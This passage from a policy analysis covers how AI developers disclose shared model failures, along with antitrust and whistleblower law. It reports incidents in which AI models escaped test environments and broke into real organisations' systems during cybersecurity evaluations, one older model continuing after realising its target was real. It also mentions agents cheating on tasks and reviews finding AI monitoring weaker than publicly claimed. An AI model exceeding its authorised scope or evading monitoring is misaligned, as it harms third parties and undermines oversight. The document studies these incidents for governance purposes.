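OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages in early July. If a rule required companies to publish the date they became aware of a problem, OpenAI could therefore give at least four dates in this case. May 26 would be the fairest date for the unwanted behaviour, but July 20 is the earliest date OpenAI appears to have known whom its models had attacked.

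OpenAI disclosed the attack within about a day of making the connection. It deserves some credit for that speed, but exposure was almost certain anyway. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers. In the game, a company in that position does better to disclose at once. The episode therefore confirms that a victim with good records can lead a company to disclose, but it does not show what OpenAI would have done if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

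### Whether other developers looked

Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days after OpenAI's announcement, and said the announcement was the reason. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic informed the organisations it could reach on July 27 and the public on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had been unaware of the intrusions.

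This is the clearest known case of one AI developer's disclosure leading to another's. Anthropic apparently had the evidence in its files without knowing it, and OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. Theories of industry-wide disclosure describe a somewhat different process, in which the second company already knows the information and fears that its silence will look bad.

Anthropic also benefited from disclosing second, because it could compare itself with OpenAI. It pointed out that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown vulnerability to get out. It regarded its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, and noted that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real. An older model, Opus 4.7, had carried on after realising the same thing.

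The open connection came from tests run with Irregular, a security company that several developers use. Irregular's tests had also let Google's Gemini models break into three companies in May. Google confirmed this only on September 18, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that similar incidents had involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and that Google was one of the few developers that had not yet disclosed any.

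| Developer | When the break-ins happened | When the developer knew | When the public heard | What came just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | The victim's announcement |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September 9 | Preparing records for an outside reviewer |
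| Google | May | By late July, according to Irregular | September 18 | A newspaper report |

Irregular's testing set-up had a shared flaw, so its position resembles that of Takata, the airbag supplier, though it behaved much better than Takata once it learned of the flaw. Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27, and Irregular says it had told all the relevant developers by the end of the month. Anthropic's findings therefore probably reached its rivals within days through their common supplier.

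If so, Google knew about seven weeks before the public did. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping the incidents quiet for months, but that is true only if Google knew well before Irregular's notice. Heather Adkins, Google's head of security engineering, responded that her team had contacted the affected companies and worked with the tester on changes. Google may have considered it enough to tell the victims without telling the public, since the incidents resulted from a tester's error and did little damage.

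The game's original numbers don't predict Google's silence. With a cover-up penalty of 20 and a one-half chance of proof, a company that stays silent after a rival discloses expects to lose 17, compared with 10 if it discloses too. If the penalty were only 5, the silent company would bear the common loss of 10, gain 3 in business and face an expected penalty of 2.5. Its expected loss would be 9.5, slightly less than if it disclosed. Early coverage suggests that the real penalty was mild. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported the news under a line attributing the problem to human error.

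On August 4 AISI, a government tester, disclosed another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so its report exposed a weakness in its own procedures as well as in Anthropic's model.

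### The price of the July disclosures

Both companies slowed their own work. OpenAI shut down the research model mainly responsible for the attack and committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. These measures were responses to the problem more than penalties for admitting it. But a company that hid such an incident could have kept training, so they are still a factor in deciding whether to disclose.

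The political response affected all large developers. On July 23 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's order. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account by DeepLearning.AI, notes that the sponsors cited the attack as an example, although their draft dated from three days before Hugging Face's announcement. Shared losses like this bill give companies a reason to stay quiet. The bill would require developers to report incidents, but not those that occur during "structured testing", so it might not have covered the attack its sponsors cited.

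Anthropic found its fourth incident because METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, was about to examine its records. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic discovered a set of test transcripts that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the incident it found there, a January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million and found no other incidents as serious.

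### What a reviewer saw behind the redactions

METR has also compared what Anthropic tells the public with what Anthropic knows. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its models and gave METR the internal version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low.

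Their best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

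Anyone who read only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. Anthropic may have had good reasons to remove the examples, such as protecting security details, and the redactions don't establish that it meant to mislead anyone. But readers, like the buyers in Milgrom's model, could protect themselves only if they could tell that something was missing. In its review, METR told the public that evidence was missing and indicated that it was unfavorable to the monitoring, without revealing the examples.

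Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback without changing their conclusions. Anthropic's restraint counts in its favour, but the public heard about the weakness only because the company permitted it.

METR had better terms for a later review of a different section, on AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended significantly on it. With this fuller access, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

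METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it explicitly noted otherwise. Such a statement is useful whether or not the redactions are important, because readers otherwise cannot tell a harmless redaction from an important one.

### Silences that nobody can count

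These episodes can't establish how often developers conceal shared flaws, because they wouldn't include a flaw that every company hid. Among them, Google's seven weeks come closest to a silence that outsiders ended. If outsiders eventually expose one in five such silences, one known case suggests about five in total, with four still hidden. If they expose nine in ten, there are probably no others. A single case provides almost no evidence about which rate is closer to the truth.

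Google's silence wasn't joint concealment either, since other developers had already told the public about the same problem. None of the episodes shows two developers that both knew of a flaw while each waited for the other, as in the game between A and B. The episodes don't rule this out, because public announcements would not reveal private messages between companies or a test that both had run and neither had published.

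The record also over-represents companies that publish a lot. Anthropic appears in every episode partly because it investigates itself and reports what it finds, so a ranking of developers by admitted failures would place it among the worst. SpaceXAI appears in none of the three episodes. It may have had no such incidents, not looked for them, or not reported them, but its high cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is a reason not to assume the first explanation.

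Anthropic's second, wider search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious, which is fairly good evidence that its own list of such incidents is complete. Nobody appears to have searched several developers' internal records in a comparable way.

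## Sharing between rivals and antitrust law

AI developers can tell one another about a shared failure mode without telling anyone else, and six of them have had a formal channel for doing so since March 2025. The channel could help several companies fix a flaw at once, but it could also let them all learn of a flaw that outsiders never hear about. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, can hinder both outcomes.

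### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about the risks of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
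- threats, such as people trying to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously

Jailbreaks clearly belong on this list, but cheating on tasks fits less well. The Forum's definition includes weaknesses that compromise a model's "intended functionality", which could cover an agent that fakes its results. But its examples all involve attackers. A member that found its agents cheating could reasonably decide that the agreement didn't apply.

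Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use shared information only for safety and security. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and conducting safety research. Warning customers or the public isn't one of them, although safety research might lead to publication.

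In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and had used them to make their systems safer. The Forum also used this material to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes.

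Outsiders can't check much of this. Felstead (2025) noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that very few details about how the sharing works were public. In its later updates, the Forum doesn't say how many flaws members have shared, who contributed them, how long the repairs took, or whether a member needs anyone's consent to publish a flaw that it has shared. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a given member contributes regularly or not at all.

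In the best-documented case of rivals hearing privately about a common problem, they heard from a testing company rather than from each other. The company, Irregular, says it told developers about the break-ins that occurred during its tests weeks before the public heard about Google's.

### Why rivals are cheaper to tell than the public

In the game between A and B, a company loses 16 if it alone discloses a flaw publicly. If it tells only its rival, it avoids both the common loss and the first-discloser penalty, because customers hear nothing. Suppose A and B talk and develop a fix, which lowers the common loss from 10 to 4. If they then say nothing publicly, each has a 0.2 chance of losing 4 plus the cover-up penalty of 20, so each expects to lose 4.8. Without the fix, each would expect to lose 6.

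The saving is small and depends on confidentiality. Once the companies talk, more people know about the flaw, and the messages are evidence that both companies knew. If talking raised the chance of exposure above 0.25, each company would expect to lose more than 6 and would do better not to talk. Companies therefore have a reason to want secrecy even when they intend to use the channel only to fix flaws.

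Once they have a fix, A and B could also announce the flaw together. Each would lose 4, slightly less than if they stayed silent, and neither would have to go first. A channel between rivals can therefore lead to public disclosure that neither company would have made alone. But if the chance of exposure were below one in six, they would prefer silence, and the channel would let each check that the other had no plans to disclose the flaw.

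The conditions that separate an embargo from concealment apply here too, such as a fixed end date and a duty to tell everyone affected. A permanent channel raises two further questions:

- **Can each member publish its own flaws without permission?** The vinyl chloride companies needed their competitors' consent to release the evidence of cancer, so any one sponsor could keep the others quiet.
- **Does someone outside the group keep a dated record of what members shared?** In the original game, a company that stays silent after its rival discloses has a one-half chance of escaping proof that it knew. A record that investigators could obtain would remove that chance and raise its expected loss from 17 to 27.

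The Forum has not answered either question in its published material. The agreement also leaves out SpaceXAI and smaller developers, so sharing among members does not reach everyone affected. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

### When companies free-ride

Economists have studied a similar problem in computer security. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled companies that can learn from one another's security work. When they share information, each spends less on security but can still be as well protected as before. Without a further incentive, however, each company would rather receive information than give it, so sharing breaks down and the companies invest too little.

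The following example, which is not from the paper, shows the problem. Suppose that A's and B's models share two flaws. Finding each flaw costs 3, repairing it saves a company 5, and telling the other company about it costs 1 in staff and lawyers' time.

| Arrangement | A gains | B gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each company finds both flaws itself | 4 | 4 |
| Each finds one flaw and tells the other | 6 | 6 |
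| Each finds one flaw, but only B tells | 7 | 1 |
| Each finds one flaw, and neither tells | 2 | 2 |

Both companies do better by sharing than by working alone, but each gains 1 by withholding its own finding, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of exclusion can solve it. A company that withholds a finding gains 1 once, but if its rival then stops sharing for good, the company loses 2 a year, the difference between 6 from sharing and 4 from working alone. By the earlier formula for retaliation, the threat works if the company values next year's money at a third or more of this year's. At a value of 0.76, the figure used earlier for an uncertain rivalry, the threat works even if the chance of getting caught is only one in six.

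Rivals can use the same threat to keep a member silent. In the earlier example, A spoke publicly because the gain of 4 outweighed the loss of 1 a year from retaliation. If its rivals could shut it out of a channel worth 2 a year, A would lose about 6.3 in total from retaliation and would stay silent. The more useful the channel is, the more a member loses by being expelled. Nothing suggests that the Forum has threatened anyone in this way.

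*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, sharing information and investing in security reinforce each other. Sharing is also more valuable for larger companies and for companies that sell closer substitutes, and both descriptions would fit the leading AI developers well.

In both models, a company suffers when its security fails, so they apply well to jailbreaks that damage a developer's reputation. They apply less well to a flaw that mainly harms other people and that customers rarely notice, because a company has little reason to pay for information about a problem when it loses little by ignoring it.

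### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) applies this law to AI developers and finds that legality depends heavily on the details of each agreement. The table gives a rough guide.

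| What the developers do | Is there an agreement? | Likely position under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each stays silent for its own reasons | No | Outside the section |
| They exchange details of a jailbreak to fix it | Yes | Rule of reason, and probably lawful |
| They agree to pause development | Yes | Risky, because it restricts output |
| They agree to hide a flaw from customers | Yes | Probably unlawful |

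The last row has some support from *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). The Supreme Court upheld a ruling against dentists who had jointly refused to give insurers patients' X-rays. The dentists argued that they were protecting the quality of care, but the Court treated their refusal as an agreement to withhold information that customers wanted. The European Commission's decision on diesel exhausts offers similar support.

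Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't cover developers who each stay silent about a shared flaw without agreeing to, however harmful their silence is. Antitrust law can therefore punish developers for agreeing to hide a flaw, but it can't require any of them to disclose it.

The law may also deter useful sharing. In testimony quoted by Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, said members had been cautious in discussing the distillation of their models by outsiders. They had talked about how to identify it, but "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which left lawyers with less to rely on. Felstead also notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale,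 possibly because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

It is hard to tell how much sharing antitrust law has prevented. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which might also have commercial reasons not to share. Just Security's contributors helped to develop the exemption they recommend, and they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The Forum's exchange of jailbreaks supports that view.

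### The dispute over an exemption

The argument became public on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate talks between them, "or at least enable" the talks through a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the proposal but said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

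Six days later, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. As Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly endorsing the essay, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lawyers argue that competition holds each company accountable for its own safety, and that collective restraint would let them all escape that accountability.

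Public replies to an essay are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, and the case concerns the pace of development, not disclosure. But it gives company lawyers a new reason to be cautious. The case also rests largely on the executives' public statements, and plaintiffs would have had much less to quote if the companies had quietly stopped looking for a flaw.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI needed special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) found that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the competition agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives and preferred direct regulation. The experts were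 asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so they could oppose an exemption for that and still support one for sharing jailbreaks.

Guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs, a weakness the subscribers' lawsuit illustrates. The government faced the same problem with cybersecurity. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of information about threats, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed an exemption in December 2015.

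Other critics distrust the request itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse", though they accept that developers need some way to hold safety talks. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed it as "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Law360 describes the requested exemption as broad, whereas Amodei called for a narrow one.

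### The Banks and Schiff bill

The most developed proposal, which predates the essay, is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or S. 5105. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on July 23. A companion bill in the U.S. House, H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Schiff's office, lists Google among the supporters. Earlier in the year, senators also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. No exemption appears to have become law.

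The bill would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help each other with six kinds of security risk, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure and AI that escapes oversight. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. A model's ability to evade monitoring would clearly count as one of these risks, but an agent's tendency to cheat on office work might not.

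A company that relies on this protection must prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce a covered risk. It must notify the Justice Department in writing before joining a coordinated delay, and the department can ask a court to stop any cooperation that would probably make the risks worse. An agreement to hide a flaw in order to protect sales would fail these tests.

But the bill does little to ensure that anyone else hears about a flaw. Companies could exchange information without notifying anyone. The Justice Department would have to keep notices of coordinated delays confidential. If five developers postponed their next models because of a shared failure mode, customers using the current models might never learn why.

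Its protection for agreements to limit testing could also serve either safety or concealment. After the break-ins of July 2026, developers might sensibly agree not to run dangerous tests with internet access. But they might also claim that a test was too dangerous when they really feared its results. The Justice Department would see the notice and could challenge the claim, but independent researchers, who might be better able to judge it, would not see the notice.

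The Forum also argues that sharing a flaw with rivals should not in itself trigger a duty to report it to regulators, because companies would then share less. That is reasonable as long as sharing doesn't exempt a company from reporting a flaw it would otherwise have had to report.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning an organisation with wider powers than the Forum, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had discussed it before Amodei's essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on September 15, and later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. It does not appear to have launched yet.

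The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Their planned standards authority is modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA can fine and expel its members, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI body would have no such supervisor, and the companies have not said how it would enforce its rules.

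Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, reports that the planned body would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would probably not cover Meta or most developers of openly available models at first. Some people in the industry worry that it would shut competitors out, and one person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

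*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, so the auditors may have to start before the body exists.

For shared failure modes, much depends on who receives the incident reports. If members reported only to an organisation that they controlled, it would be one more private channel between rivals. Letting members vote on each disclosure would not help much. In the original game, both companies prefer joint silence, so they would vote for it. The body would need to commit to publishing before its members knew which flaws they would find. At a minimum, it would have to publish:

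- a notice of each shared flaw soon after members hear of it, with its severity and a date for fuller disclosure, but no details that would help an attacker
- the names of the members whose models had the flaw, and whether they had repaired it by that date
- the results of every required test, since members could otherwise show only their best ones
- a statement of whether anything it withheld would change a reader's conclusions, as METR has provided for some of its reviews

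If membership stayed small, publishing all this might lead customers to think that models from developers outside the body were safer, because only flaws in members' models would be listed publicly. The body could reduce that risk by testing outsiders' models for each flaw it published, at least where anyone can buy or download them.

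## Whistleblowers

A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. In the game between A and B, the chance of exposure, p, included exposure by employees as well as by outside researchers and journalists. The risk from employees depends on how many know of the flaw, how long the secret lasts and how willing each is to speak.

### A formula for leaks

Suppose that N people know about a concealed flaw and that each speaks out at a yearly rate λ, independently of the others. Over t years, the chance that at least one of them speaks is

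1 − exp(−λNt).

If λ is 0.0005, about one person in 2,000 speaks out each year. Over two years, the chance of a leak is 18% for a group of 200 and 63% for a group of 1,000. Joint silence between A and B stopped being stable once p, the chance of a leak, passed 0.53. At this rate, a group of about 760 people would reach that level in two years.

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a slightly more complicated formula and estimates the leak rate from three American secrets that came out. The last column below applies each rate to the simpler formula.

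| Secret | People assumed to know | Years until exposure | Yearly leak rate per person | Chance that 1,000 people leak within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0000041 | 0.8% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0000042 | 0.8% |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 | 39% |

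The highest rate is about 60 times the lowest, and both could be far off. Grimes deliberately overestimated how many people knew, which makes each person look more discreet. If the FBI's 28 hair analysts were the only people who knew about the unsound tests, the rate per person would be about 18 times higher. But as The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out* points out, Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which makes people look less discreet than they are. The rate of 0.0005 is only an illustration, since it is about twice Grimes's highest estimate.

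### Why colleagues stay silent together

The formula treats each person's decision as independent, but one event can frighten a whole workforce. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Whichever account is right, her former colleagues may have become more cautious about raising concerns.

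Shared beliefs have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that everyone at a company believes silence is justified, perhaps because a fix is supposedly close, so nobody speaks. Otherwise, each person speaks at a rate of 0.001 per year. The average rate is still 0.0005, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 people leaks within two years falls from 63% to 43%. However many people know, that chance can't exceed 50%, which is below the 53% at which joint silence fails.

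Companies can also limit how many people know about the flaw. If only five people understand it, the chance of a leak within two years is 0.5%. Even when nobody restricts access, few people may understand the flaw, because employees often see only part of the problem. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for instance, OpenAI staff saw several warning signs but did not connect them.

Speaking up also does not guarantee that a problem will be exposed. Frederic Whitehurst, who revealed the problems with the FBI's tests, sent several hundred letters about them between 1992 and 1997, but his superiors ignored the letters.

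### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using about 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. The true share for employees may be higher, since a journalist who broke a story could have had a secret tip from one.

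Of the whistleblowing employees whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous.

Money seems to make a large difference to whether employees report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. These awards are most relevant in healthcare, because the government pays for much of it. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the gap remained after they controlled for other differences between industries. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average.

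They found no sign that legal protection alone had any effect. That result is weaker, because Congress introduced the protection they studied in 2002 and their data end in 2004. Bankhead (2010) reports that many whistleblowers in a study of healthcare fraud felt their awards did not match their sacrifices.

The False Claims Act would rarely help someone who exposed a dangerous AI model, because a flaw can harm users without any fraud against the government. If a developer sells shares and misleads its investors about a flaw, a whistleblower could seek an award through the SEC's programme instead. This route may matter more now that Anthropic has filed to go public.

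### The Hyundai engineer

The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, also pays for information about defects. In 2016 Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, flew to Washington with an internal report from the company's quality control team (Posky, *NHTSA Gives Hyundai Safety Whistleblower $24 Million*, 2021). Kim's lawyers say the evidence showed that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding a design flaw that made engines seize and catch fire (Axios, *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower*, 2021).

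In November 2020 both companies accepted penalties totalling $210 million after NHTSA concluded that they had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and given it inaccurate information about the defects. A year later the agency paid its first whistleblower award, of more than $24 million. The award was the legal maximum, 30% of the $81 million the companies had paid in cash.

Kim waited five years for the money and could not have counted on it, since NHTSA had never paid an award before. The case is good evidence that one insider with documents can expose a safety defect, but weak evidence of how many others would come forward for a similar sum.

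### When the flaw belongs to everyone

Hyundai and Kia used the same engines, so one engineer's evidence exposed both. Rival AI developers with a shared failure mode likewise depend on one another's employees to stay quiet. If 200 people at each of four developers know of the flaw, a developer that considers only its own staff would estimate an 18% chance of a leak over two years. The chance that someone at any of the four speaks in that time is 55%.

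But an employee of A can usually prove only what A knew. Suppose a leak is equally likely to come from A or B, and outsiders have a 50% chance of proving that the other company knew too. The company whose employee speaks loses 30 (the common loss plus the cover-up penalty), and the other expects to lose 20. Each company's expected loss from a leak is therefore 25, so joint silence stays stable until the chance of exposure reaches 0.64 instead of 0.53.

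An employee who moves from A to B weakens this protection. The employee may know that both companies found the flaw, and could be the witness investigators need to tell whether the companies agreed to stay silent or did so independently. The move can also spread knowledge of the flaw, since someone who has seen a failure at A knows where to look for it at B. A confidentiality agreement may forbid the employee to mention the failure, but it can't stop B from running a test the employee suggests.

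Engineers who expose a shared flaw may face a greater personal risk than those who expose a flaw unique to one developer, because they embarrass most of the companies that might otherwise hire them. The risk may extend to relatives. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's law on frontier AI, notes that couples in the San Francisco area often both work in the industry, and that the law doesn't protect family members from retaliation.

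The employee may also be unable to name any law the company broke. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Sayidali and colleagues give a later example. If someone at OpenAI had predicted that a model might break out of its test environment and warned the government, it's unclear whether American law would have protected that person.

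This problem is worse when a flaw results from methods the whole industry uses, because each company can reply that it followed normal practice.

### What the law protects now

California legislators wrote SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, partly with such warnings in mind. The European Union has extended its general whistleblower law to cover its AI Act, and the US Congress is considering a national law.

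| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, general rule | All employees | Violations of the law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate |
| California, SB 53's additional rule | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk, even if legal | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate |
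| EU Whistleblowing Directive | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, if EU law governs the relationship | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Employees, and contractors in the June 2026 version | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, even if legal | Federal authorities, Congress or a manager |

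California's SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if they have reasonable cause to believe that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Cheating by agents on office work would not qualify, even if every developer's agents did it. A model's ability to evade monitoring is closer to qualifying, but the employee would still have to connect it to a disaster on that scale.

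Any employee may report a violation of SB 53. The law prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so an employee who knows that a published safety claim is false can report it as a violation. If the company says nothing, the employee may have no violation to report.

The protection itself is fairly strong on paper. Under the statute, as published by FindLaw, an employee need only show that a protected report contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

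LawAI identifies several gaps in SB 53. The law leaves out contractors, although developers often rely on them to test models, and it doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes public. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for one with more than $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages. It is also unclear who counts as responsible for critical safety incidents, a term that might cover most security staff or only a small safety team. A campaigner who had supported an early draft told the San Francisco Public Press, in *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that lawmakers had "winnowed" the protections down to certain people and certain threats.

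**Exit agreements.** The employees who signed the 2024 letter also objected to broad confidentiality agreements. That year Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo had little legal protection at the time, but SB 53 now forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. The ban doesn't apply to contracts that restrict what employees tell journalists.

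SB 53 therefore removes one threat to whistleblowers but offers them no reward. A one-in-twelve chance of an award like Kim's would be worth about $2 million, enough to offset the loss Kokotajlo risked.

**Europe.** The Whistleblowing Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, although some countries may be slow to update their laws. Koivula and Koch explain in a guide to the rules that people can report to an authority without first telling their employer. They can go public if they get no adequate response within the time limit, normally three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The employer must prove that any punishment was unrelated to the report, and relatives and colleagues are also protected.

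The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act for the most capable models, has run a whistleblowing tool since November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions without revealing who they are. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff members receive all reports and that people outside the EU may use the tool. An engineer in California could report confidentially but would have no European protection against retaliation. This limits the tool's value for exposing shared failure modes, since most leading developers are American.

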